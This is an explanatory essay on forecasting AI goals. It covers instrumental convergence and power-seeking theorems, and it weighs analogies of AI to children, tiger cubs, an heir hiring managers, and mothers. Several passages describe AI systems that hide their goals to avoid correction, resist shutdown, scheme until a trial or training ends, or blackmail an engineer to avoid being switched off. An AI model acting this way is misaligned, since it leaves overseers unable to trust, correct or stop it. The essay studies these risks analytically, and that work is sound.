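Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants to save the airline money from one that wants to cost it money and reasons backwards.

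The simplest explanations also include some useless ones, such as that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, for its own sake. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to describe their mistakes. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is less secure than the proof, because the length of an explanation written as a program depends on the programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are longer rests on examples like this one.

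People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation, for instance about what counts as a mistake. When a student fails an exam, hardly anyone concludes that she wanted to fail. These assumptions work reasonably well because people resemble one another, and a forecaster who applies them to a new AI is assuming that it resembles people too.

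### Weakness can hide a goal

When a system doesn't do something, it may be unwilling or it may be unable. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of resisting an off-switch. To resist because of its goals, a system has to know that it runs on a computer that people can switch off, and that its goals are less likely to be achieved if they do. It also has to be able to plan backwards from a goal to actions in very different areas, such as computer security and human psychology. A system without these abilities will let people switch it off, whatever its goals are.

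Arbital points out that a very capable system may also have a reason to hide its goals, because it may understand people well enough to realise that they would change those goals if they knew about them.

To see how much this matters, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a goal it would resist shutdown to protect. She switches it off and sees no resistance. With invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

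| System | Chance of visible resistance if it has the goal | Chance that it has the goal, after she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak to understand the switch | 2% | 49% |
| Able to resist but not to hide its goal | 90% | 9% |
| Able to resist, but usually hides its goal | 20% | 44% |

A forecaster can learn a lot from a system's good behaviour only if the system could have misbehaved and couldn't have hidden its reasons for behaving well. In an early test, a weak system usually couldn't have misbehaved.

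### What having a goal implies

A forecaster who can't identify a system's goal can still ask what follows from its having one. Philosophers disagree about whether present systems have goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, cite an argument that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine couldn't play chess or manage someone's finances without wanting anything, though he sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument.

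Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could go together with nearly any goal. It rules out the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would have good goals simply because it was intelligent. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally probable.

Stephen Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that some means would serve almost any goal, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom listed five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. Later writers often group these means under the term "power".

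Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the idea is older than AI. The political philosopher John Rawls used it to argue that people with very different life plans would all want certain basic goods, and so could agree on principles of justice. Bostrom's conclusion is much less reassuring, because a machine's reasons to get resources might not include reasons to share them.

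### One room or three

A small example shows how we can predict an agent's choice while knowing nothing about its goal. An agent faces two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a corridor with three rooms. The agent will stay forever in the room it picks and cares only about which room that is. We can represent its unknown preferences by drawing a value for each of the four rooms independently from the same distribution.

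Each room has a one in four chance of being the best, and three of the rooms are behind the door on the right, so the agent will choose that door three times in four. With k rooms on the left and m on the right, the probability that it goes right is m / (m + k). The agent doesn't have to like power or having options, since it only wants one particular room.

The result changes considerably if the situation does. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

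| Change to the example | Chance of choosing the right door |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| A guard assigns the agent one of the three rooms at random | 50% |
| The agent considers only the first step, and both first steps have random values | 50% |
| Going right costs the agent 0.25 | 50% |
| Going right costs the agent 0.5 | 27% |

The guard removes the advantage because having more rooms helps only if the agent can choose among them. The cost figures come from the formula 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, where c is the cost as a fraction of the whole range of values. A cost of a quarter of that range is enough to cancel the tendency.

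The third row is about how far ahead the agent plans. Researchers usually describe this with a *discount rate*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. Rooms ten steps away count for about 90% of their value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.1% at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent looks only at the next step, so the number of rooms further on makes no difference.

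### The theorem about optimal agents

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind. Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions. The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- Each state has a fixed reward, and the agent behaves optimally, so no other way of acting would earn it more.
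- The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Rewards it collects along the way don't matter.
- One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Neither set shares states with the other long-run outcomes that could be best for some goal.
- "Most" goals means most rearrangements. Take any assignment of rewards to states, list every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, and count each one equally.

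Under these assumptions, the larger set contains an optimal outcome for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller set does. If the four rooms have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, 18 of the 24 possible arrangements put the 10 behind the right door. The theorem covers far more complicated environments, but it guarantees only that the larger set contains an optimal outcome in at least as many arrangements as the smaller set, not in three-quarters of them.

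Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. In their model, an agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so shutdown is like the single room on the left. If the agent could instead reach many different lasting states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. If Pac-Man would die immediately by going left but could still reach thousands of lasting outcomes by going right, an optimal player with an arbitrary goal will tend to go right.

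However, the agent doesn't always choose the path with more options. Suppose a direct road leads to two end states, and a detour leads to a junction where the agent can reach those two or a third. The junction gives the agent more power, but an agent that minds even a slight delay will take the detour only if it prefers the third state to the other two, which happens one time in three.

Greater ability can also reverse the prediction. In another of their examples, a left turn leads to two end states that are easy to find. A right turn leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that hasn't found these actions knows of two end states on the left and one on the right, so with random preferences it will go left two times in three. Once it has found both actions, it will go right three times in five. A forecaster who extrapolated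 from the weak agent's choices would therefore expect the strong one to favor the wrong turn, even though its goals had not changed.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that real-world agents seldom know the full state of their surroundings. They expect their main conclusions to still hold in these cases, but don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

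### How large the bias is

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, and he finds a much weaker tendency than Bostrom's list suggests. When the agent makes only one decision, between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, however different their consequences. With three or more actions, the agent is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, the agent chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He proves that each of three actions always has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, as long as the agent's desires can depend on which action it takes.

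When one decision leads to others, he finds a bias towards keeping choices open, which agrees with the example of the rooms. If an agent sees a different prize every day and can take only one, it will usually pass up the first. For example, if there are ten prizes and it values them at random, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best.

But an agent may have to risk death to keep its choices open. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. With up to ten rounds, there are 11 possible plans, and ten of them begin by playing. An agent with random desires that chooses a plan and sticks to it will therefore probably play.

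That example depends on treating "safely alive" as a single outcome. If the survivor could go on to do many things it might care about, the safe option would keep them all available, while each round of roulette would put them at risk. Gallow has shown that a bias towards having more choices doesn't always favour survival, but not that random agents would usually be reckless.

He considers the tendency to keep one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. The three possible outcomes are the first prize with its old desires, the second prize with its old desires, and the first prize with its new desires. If the agent values these independently at random, there is a two-in-three chance that the best outcome is one in which it keeps its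 desires.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes even this item, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals. It is a weaker objection to Gallow's example, which needs only an agent that uses its present desires to compare the likely results before it decides.

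Even a real bias may make an action only slightly more likely. Gallow notes that someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either.

### Useful means that an agent doesn't pursue

Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means would help with many goals. This doesn't follow, because an agent may have good reason not to pursue a means that would help it. Gallow says being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to collect resources first.

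*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops this objection. Showing that power would help an agent achieve a goal doesn't show that the agent will seek power, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that the system would seek power even if that meant completely disempowering humanity. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point by comparing AIs to states, which can want power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

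The theorem about optimal agents avoids part of this objection. The reward function in the theorem covers everything the agent cares about, so it already reflects how the agent weighs its goals against one another. If the agent cares about people, outcomes that harm them will have low rewards. But when the rewards are shuffled at random, the agent is as likely to value harm as to dislike it. The remaining question is whether random goals are a good model of the goals real systems will have.

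Sharadin attacks Bostrom's argument at an earlier step. He sets it out as follows:

1. An agent has a reason to do something if, and only if, doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
3. So almost any such agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise but says that the second depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Some philosophers define this by whether an action makes success more likely, and others by how well the action fits the goal. He argues that neither kind of account supports the second premise, and concludes that the argument shouldn't worry anyone unless somebody finds an account that does.

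This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the argument in that form, but a forecaster doesn't need the word "promote". The calculation about the rooms needs only an agent that picks the outcome it values most, and so does Turner and colleagues' theorem. Neither justifies the word "extreme", because they support a preference for more options but don't show how far an agent would go to get them. Even Sharadin's third step would give the agent only a reason that its other reasons might outweigh.

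### Goals that come from training

Developers don't choose goals at random, and Gallow grants that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

Suppose the developer wants her agent to choose the single room on the left, which represents stopping when told to. She thinks her training has a 90% chance of giving it that preference, and that otherwise its preferences will be random. The chance that it turns right is then 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%, a tenth of the original 75%. This forecast depends mostly on the 90% estimate, which has to come from evidence about training.

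She also can't be sure that failures would be random. The experiments with insecure code showed that training can go wrong in a recognisable way, producing a model that behaves like a malicious character. Such a character might seek power more often than a random agent would, while a model that had only learned useless habits might do so less often. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

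Assuming that a system's goals are random is most useful as a starting point for a forecaster who has no other information. The more she learns about the system's training, the less weight she should give this assumption.

### What counts as one outcome

The 75% figure also depends on how the forecaster counts the rooms. Suppose the room on the left has three chairs, and the agent might care which one it sits in. If each chair counts as a separate outcome, there are three outcomes on each side, and the chance of going right falls to 50%. If the three rooms on the right differ only in the shade of their paint, it may make more sense to count them as one, which also gives 50%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals doesn't know which of these differences it cares about.

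Gallow raises this problem for earlier proofs, many of which describe outcomes too coarsely to include what the agent did to reach them. For example, a machine that calculates pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources, but a model that leaves out the interruption can't represent this preference.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a better approach by comparing the ranges of probabilities that an agent can bring about. The number of possible outcomes then doesn't matter if the agent can't choose among them. For example, the world might go on in many ways after an agent is shut down, but the agent can't steer it towards any of them.

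Suppose the left door leads to one of a thousand rooms, picked at random. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left door is worth about 0.5 to almost every agent. The right door is better unless all three of its rooms are worth less than 0.5, which happens one time in eight. So the agent goes right about 87.5% of the time, even though there are far more rooms on the left.

### When power is within reach

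Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected value and isn't indifferent to everything. He also assumes that its preferences are no more likely to favour one outcome than another and that none are ruled out in advance, but not that it values different outcomes independently. If one option lets such an agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Survival usually fits this description, at least roughly, because an agent that stays alive can still choose to do nothing.

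Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all of them without information about the agent's goals. In his proof, an agent must choose between two abilities. If there are ten possible outcomes, the first ability lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

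| Agent | Value of ruling out an outcome | Value of boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and is content with the rest | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Wants one outcome and dislikes the rest | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad result, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good result. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind she is dealing with can't predict which ability the agent will choose, or say which gives it more power in a sense that would help her predict its choice.

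This problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. Nearly every agent in his model would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without such power or seeking it had very serious downsides. But he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an agent will do if it lives among many others that can resist it, as powerful people do today.

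The prediction is therefore most useful for a system that could realistically overpower everyone else, which is also the case with the fewest precedents. Tarsney adds that seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. If a group ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, every member has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. He also points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be enough to worry about, so a forecast can be a good reason for precautions even when it is too uncertain to predict what an agent will do.

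### Using the tendency in a forecast

If the airline's agent handles one conversation at a time, remembers nothing afterwards, and can only rebook passengers, pay refunds or call an employee, extra access or resources would rarely help it in the few minutes a conversation lasts. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing from instrumental convergence about what the agent will do.

Now suppose the airline puts the agent in charge of customer service for a year. It can rent computers, request new permissions and give instructions to other agents, and the developers have trained it to improve results over many months. Wider access would help with many of the goals it might have acquired. The forecaster should therefore raise her estimate that it will try to get more access than it needs, especially if access is easy to get and nobody is likely to object. She still can't tell whether it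 will ask a manager, exploit a security flaw or make do with what it has.

All that remains of instrumental convergence is a tendency to prefer more control over the future. Its strength depends on the agent's options, their downsides, and how far ahead the agent plans. This tendency isn't enough to forecast any particular act.

The airline can partly measure this tendency by offering the agent permissions it doesn't need, with different penalties for taking them, such as a delay or a lower score on its assigned task, and recording how often it takes them. If the agent takes them only when there is no penalty, that is some evidence that the tendency is weak, provided that the agent understood what the permissions would let it do and didn't recognise the test.

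## Testing an argument that compares AI to a child

Little can be inferred from an unknown goal, so people who write about AI often reason from a kind of mind they know better. Many compare AI to a human child, because everybody has been a child and many people have raised one. A forecaster will hear that developers should bring an AI up well, that a harmless young AI may grow into a dangerous adult, and that people have always taken this sort of risk by having children. She should test each argument separately, because they support different conclusions and have different faults.

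### What people use childhood to prove

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers build a "child machine" and educate it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages.

Turing wanted a practical way to make a machine intelligent, but later writers applied his idea to values. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued that any AI with general intelligence will have to start in a "baby-like" state, and that a proper education is the best hope of making it safe. The computer scientist De Kai also treats AI systems as children in *Raising AI* (2025). A Manila Bulletin column, *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), complains that companies instead produce "adult" AIs from huge amounts of text and then act shocked when the AIs bluff or make things up.

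Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares people today to somebody with a cute tiger cub. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (2025), he says that person should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up.

In other comparisons, the human is the child. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Hinton now compares future people to a baby and AI to its mother. Some people still compare AI to the child, and point out that parents have children without knowing how they will turn out.

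| Argument | Premise about the familiar case | Premise about AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | A good upbringing tends to give a child good values | A new AI knows little, and its developers control what it experiences | Developers can give an AI good values by raising it well |
| Tiger cub | A cub is gentle while it is small, whatever it will do later | A new AI is still weak | Its good behaviour now doesn't show that it will be safe later |
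| Heir | A child can't find out adults' motives by testing them | Developers will have to judge systems more capable than they are | Good performance won't show developers that a system has good motives |
| Mother | A baby can influence a more intelligent adult because she cares about it | Developers could make an AI care about people in the same way | People could live safely with a more intelligent AI |
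| Parents' gamble | People reasonably have children without knowing how they will turn out | Nobody knows how an AI will turn out | People can reasonably build one |

### A test in four steps

Two things that are alike in some ways may differ in the one that matters. The following steps make it easier to notice when they do:

1. Name the relation that the conclusion depends on, meaning whatever makes the familiar case turn out as it does.
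2. Check that the relation really holds in the familiar case.
3. Check that it holds for the AI system, using evidence about AI and not another comparison.
4. Look for a difference between the two cases that would reverse the conclusion.

The tiger cub comparison depends on young animals behaving gently whether or not they will be dangerous later, as both tiger cubs and puppies do. Weak AI systems also behave well whether or not they will be dangerous later, as the off-switch example showed, so their good behaviour is hardly any reassurance.

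Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub also suggests that AI will grow up dangerous, but it gives no reason to think so. People worry about tiger cubs because they have seen adult tigers. Nobody has seen what today's AI will grow into, so calling it a tiger cub rather than a puppy assumes that it will become dangerous. Hinton has since strengthened his case. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes him describing "a tiger cub that can already blackmail you", a reference to models that tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch them off. That behavior is evidence about AI systems themselves, and it would support his warning equally well without the comparison.

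### Raising an AI well

The upbringing argument depends on how a learner responds to being taught. A child and a cat in the same house both hear English every day, but only the child learns to speak it. *Why can't we just make a "child AI" and raise it?* argues that children learn values in a similar way, using mental equipment that they have evolved and that an AI will not automatically have. The argument therefore requires a learner with drives that turn a kind upbringing into a kind adult.

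For children, this holds up to a point. Some parents try very hard to pass on their religion and fail. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the Soviet attempt to create a selfless "New Soviet Man", which failed because human nature was less malleable than the planners thought. It also argues that even the way children respond to upbringing comes from how human brains work. Some children learn to be cruel and others kind, but people are predisposed to both.

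The premise about AI was more plausible in 2015 than it is now. Bieger and his co-authors imagined a system that would start with almost no knowledge and few resources. It would be too weak to charm its keepers or hide its intelligence, and the keepers could stop whenever they became uncomfortable. Today's language models get most of their abilities in pretraining, and developers teach them how to behave mostly after that. The airline's model, for example, was trained on a great deal of text about fraud before anybody told it to be honest with passengers.

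Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want to change this order. They argue that pretraining leaves a model with a mixture of personas, one for each sort of author in the text, and that later training only covers this up. Their remedy is to rewrite the text:

- All of it would come from the point of view of one learner, so that *Moby Dick* would begin with "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*."
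- Facts would arrive as experiences, for example in a talk about forestry with a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land.
- The learner would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- Simple material would come before difficult material, and good values would be present from the first word.

Aydin and colleagues expect this to tie a model's skills to its values, making it hard to turn the skills against the values. They would have existing models do the rewriting, since no group of people could rewrite that much text. They admit that these models are easy to corrupt, but point out that nobody would be trying to corrupt them during the rewriting. They also acknowledge that developers would have to commit to one set of values at the start, that customers may prefer a model they can adapt to any purpose, and that the method may not be enough by itself.

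The proposal is reasonable, but comparing AI to a child adds little support for it. A child already wants the attention and comfort his grandfather gives him. A model that reads about the grandfather can learn to predict the grandfather's words without sharing his motives.

The model might still acquire the grandfather's values, because models seem to pick up whole characters from text. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same facts, one from ordinary text and one from the rewritten text. They could then fine-tune both on insecure code and compare how often each becomes misaligned. Aydin and his co-authors report no such experiment.

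Bieger and colleagues also weaken their own case. They say that nobody can predict how such a system will behave in the middle to long term, even with its full source code, because its behaviour will depend on its experience. If so, nobody can predict from the code how it will respond to a good education either. They recognise that researchers will need to study running systems, and their confidence in education isn't justified until those studies are done.

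The argument also depends on somebody being in charge of the upbringing. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book, accepts his comparison but disagrees about who the parents are. The people whose writing goes into the training text influence the model without controlling anything, while the developer controls the training and the airline later writes the instructions. Good parenting by one of them may have little effect if the others do something different.

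An AI may lack inherited social drives, and this is the difference from a child most likely to reverse the conclusion. Some people understand what others value but don't value it themselves. If an AI were like that, a better education would mainly make it better at seeming good. *Raise It, Don't Cage It*, an online essay in favour of the upbringing approach, warns that a child who avoids stealing only from fear of punishment will steal when nobody is looking. It recommends teaching understanding instead of rules. But a developer would need to tell whether her model had learned understanding or only rules, and a model that recognises tests can pass them in either case.

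Training also differs from raising a child in that it edits the mind directly, which partly favours the developer. She can undo a bad week of training, or train the same model a thousand times and change one thing each time, as no parent can with a child. She therefore doesn't need the model to respond to kindness as a child would, as long as she can find some training to which it responds well. The disadvantage is that anyone else with access to the weights can train the model further. Training on insecure code led GPT-4o to something like admiration for Hitler, an effect that reading careless programs wouldn't have on a decent adult.

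*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* considers a more careful version of the argument, in which developers first build an AI with human-like social instincts and only then give it suitable experiences. It describes the idea that a loving family would be enough as tempting but mistaken. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has also responded to the proposal to raise an AI like a child. The main lesson viewers have drawn from his response is that the difficult part is first building a system that would be safe and useful to raise that way.

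### The heir and her chief executive

Cotra's heir owns a company worth a trillion dollars and has no adult she can trust. She has to hire someone to run the company, invest her money and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where she goes to school. She can't read a CV or call a former employer, so she can only interview the candidates or give them a trial.

Because she is so rich, all sorts of people apply. Cotra calls those who genuinely want to look after her *Saints*. *Sycophants* want to please her in the short term or to follow her instructions to the letter. *Schemers* want the company for purposes of their own. Every test an eight-year-old is likely to think of has the same problem:

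| The heir's test | How a Sycophant passes | How a Schemer passes |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for plans and picks the one that makes most sense to her | Offers a poor plan that sounds good to a child | Says whatever will get the job |
| She shows how she would decide and picks the adult who decides most like her | Decides as an eight-year-old would, which ruins the company | Copies her until the job is safe |
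| She lets each candidate take charge for a while and picks the one who does best | Keeps her happy and neglects the long term | Behaves well until the trial is over |

The conclusion depends on the heir knowing less than the people she judges and seeing only their behaviour. Her age makes this easier to see but isn't essential, since a patient choosing a surgeon has a milder form of the same problem.

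An eight-year-old plausibly can't assess a five-year business plan, but a real child with a fortune would have a guardian and a court to protect her. Adults who hire people more skilled than themselves rely on licences, references and past results. Cotra's story removes nearly all of this help. It therefore shows that tests of behaviour may not be enough by themselves, but it leaves open what other evidence could add.

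Developers have some help that the heir lacks. A new model has no track record, but related models do. A developer can test copies of the same model a thousand times, changing one word each time, and no copy remembers the earlier tests. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings. Cotra wrote that these were largely inscrutable, but researchers have since found patterns inside GPT-4o that are associated with misaligned behaviour. None of this can reliably identify a Schemer that knows when it is being tested.

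Evidence from ordinary AI systems also supports the premise that different "motives" can earn the same score, and it doesn't depend on the comparison to a child. Cotra invents a kind of object called a "thneeb" and shows several examples, all red and all the same shape. When people have to choose between an object of that shape in another colour and a red object of a different shape, they tend to choose the one with the same shape. Neural networks usually choose the red one. Both rules fit every example, so you can't tell from a perfect training score which one a network has learned.

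A bigger weakness of the story is that applicants arrive with their motives, while a model gets whatever motives it has from training. Cotra compares hiring to training, which searches through a vast number of possible models and settles on one that performs well. The comparison is fair, but the story leaves out how many of the applicants are Saints, which depends partly on how the developer chooses to train the model.

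Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are Saints. If every applicant has the same 90% chance of passing the heir's test, and she picks at random from those who pass, her chance of hiring a Saint is still 20%. If a better test passes 90% of the Saints but only 45% of the others, 18 Saints and 36 others remain, and her chance rises to a third. If 90 of the 100 applicants were Saints, even the useless first test would give her a 90% chance.

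So a forecaster can't get a probability from the story. Cotra makes this point when she describes how optimists and pessimists disagree. Some optimists expect an honest model to be the easiest kind for training to find. Others think all three types are too human, because a model may work from habit and have no long-term goals. Pessimists expect such goals to emerge because long-term goals help with complex tasks, and they think Schemers are easier to find than Saints.

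Being able to edit the candidates' minds doesn't reverse Cotra's conclusion. A developer who suspects that her model is a Sycophant can train it further whenever it deceives her. But the model may then become honest or learn to hide its deceptions better, and she has to tell these outcomes apart with the same kinds of test. The heir argument holds up better than the upbringing argument because its conclusion is only that good performance doesn't prove good motives. Armstrong and Mindermann proved something close to this without mentioning children.

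### A mother and her baby

Hinton uses his newer comparison to argue that a weaker mind can live safely with a stronger one. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him calling a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He hopes developers can give AI something like a maternal instinct.

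He was still making the case in October 2026. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told a festival in Tenerife that getting rid of the tiger cub isn't an option, because AI offers too many benefits, and that the sensible course is to move from the cub to the mother. He added that people should think of these systems as "our mothers" rather than their assistants.

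In this comparison, the baby's cry affects the mother because she cares. This is true of most mothers, although Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether a "maternal instinct" exists even in humans. The comparison requires only that mothers usually care, whatever the cause. But a mother's care gives the baby less control than Hinton's wording suggests. A baby can get its mother up at night but has no say in where the family lives. If people had only that much influence over a superintelligence, it might keep them safe and still make every important decision for them.

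Hinton's explanation of why mothers care makes it harder to extend the mother-child relation to AI. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), he says that evolution did a great deal to shape maternal behaviour and that hormones reward mothers for it. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that such an instinct depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. The objection doesn't show that Hinton's plan is impossible, because an AI without hormones might still care about people. But we can't assume it will unless someone finds another way to produce that care. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for this.

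Hinton also argues that the caring would last. He says even an AI that could rewrite its own code wouldn't want to remove the instinct, just as a tired mother may want to sleep but wouldn't want to stop caring whether her baby cries. But an agent might protect any goal for this reason, including a bad one, so the argument is reassuring only if developers have already succeeded in making the AI care.

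TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* (2025) reports Hinton as saying that mothers face social pressure as well as biological drives. A mother who neglects her baby has to answer to relatives, neighbours and courts, who are all about as capable as she is. A superintelligence would have nobody like that to answer to unless there were other systems of similar ability, and this difference could reverse the conclusion. The article adds that Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer-vision researcher, was sceptical of the maternal instincts idea, and that Hinton admitted the technical details were unclear.

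### Accepting the risk of having children

Some defenders of AI development say that a few children become saints, a few become psychopaths, and nobody refuses to have children for that reason. The argument works only if the reasons the parents' risk is acceptable also apply to AI. One reason is that people have been raising children for a very long time and know roughly how often it goes badly. Another is that a badly behaved adult can do only limited harm.

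A child also grows up under conditions that need not hold for an AI system. The child's strength, knowledge and judgement grow together over about 20 years, among people who can stop a three-year-old's tantrum or a thirteen-year-old's theft. Other children grow up at the same rate, and even the most gifted adult isn't more capable than all the others put together.

Copying changes the risk even if an AI is no more capable than a person. Suppose one child in 100 grows up to do serious harm. Out of 10,000 children, about 100 will, and the other 9,900 can help restrain them. Now suppose a new model has a 1% chance of being equally harmful, and a company runs 10,000 copies of it. There is a 99% chance that none is harmful and a 1% chance that all are. The average number that are harmful is 100 in both cases, but human societies have experience only with the first case.

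Hinton prefers to compare the risk with a bus journey. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed all of Hinton's predictions as wrong and said no science supported his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This comparison assumes the 10% figure, which Huang rejects. If Hinton's estimate is even roughly right, the gamble is much worse than the one parents take, but neither comparison helps to show whether it is right.

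### Evolution as a comparison

Writers who find the comparison to childhood too reassuring often use evolution as an analogy instead. Cotra uses it to explain how a Schemer might arise. Evolution selected humans for having many surviving offspring, and it gave them drives that used to serve this end, such as the desire for allies and useful skills. People still care about friendship and success at work, even when these don't help them reproduce.

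She then imagines a model that developers train to design drugs. Learning physics and chemistry nearly always improves its designs, so it comes to want that knowledge for its own sake. Later it realises that its developers would train this curiosity away if they noticed it, so it concentrates on designing drugs until they release it, and then does as it likes.

Selecting for one result can produce a mind that wants something else. Humans are one example, and the red thneebs are a similar, small-scale example in neural networks. But human evolution is a single case, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

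People also use evolution to support a stronger claim, that a system which behaved well in training will behave differently in the world, as modern people behave differently from their ancestors. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, following Quintin Pope, objects that each modern person learned from birth in modern surroundings, rather than training on the savannah and then moving to the city. Comparing ancient and modern people therefore means comparing two training runs on different data, whereas a model that moves from the test room to the airline is one trained system in a new situation.

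Barnett asks why people don't compare training to learning within a human lifetime instead of to evolution, since a brain, like a model, adjusts continually in response to rewards and errors. One reply is that genes are the most fixed part of a person, somewhat like a model's weights after pretraining, and that they come almost entirely from what worked for our ancestors. Barnett's objection still seems right to me against the stronger claim. Evolution could shape human values only through genes, while training adjusts a model's weights directly. That should give developers closer control than evolution had, although they control the model's score most closely. But the lifetime comparison has its own bias, because it suggests that good teaching works while taking a person's inherited drives for granted.

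### Whether to use comparisons at all

The choice between evolution and a lifetime illustrates Barnett's wider complaint. He thinks most comparisons in debates about AI risk establish almost nothing about how real systems behave, yet leave people feeling that they have a model of those systems. He also thinks people choose them for the feeling they produce. Cotra has compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might attack its keeper as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows that a bad result is possible, but sees no reason to think it more likely than a good one.

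He accepts comparisons that explain or illustrate an idea, as long as nobody mistakes them for evidence. He thinks a forecaster who wants a probability should collect every relevant case, including those that don't support her view, and count the results.

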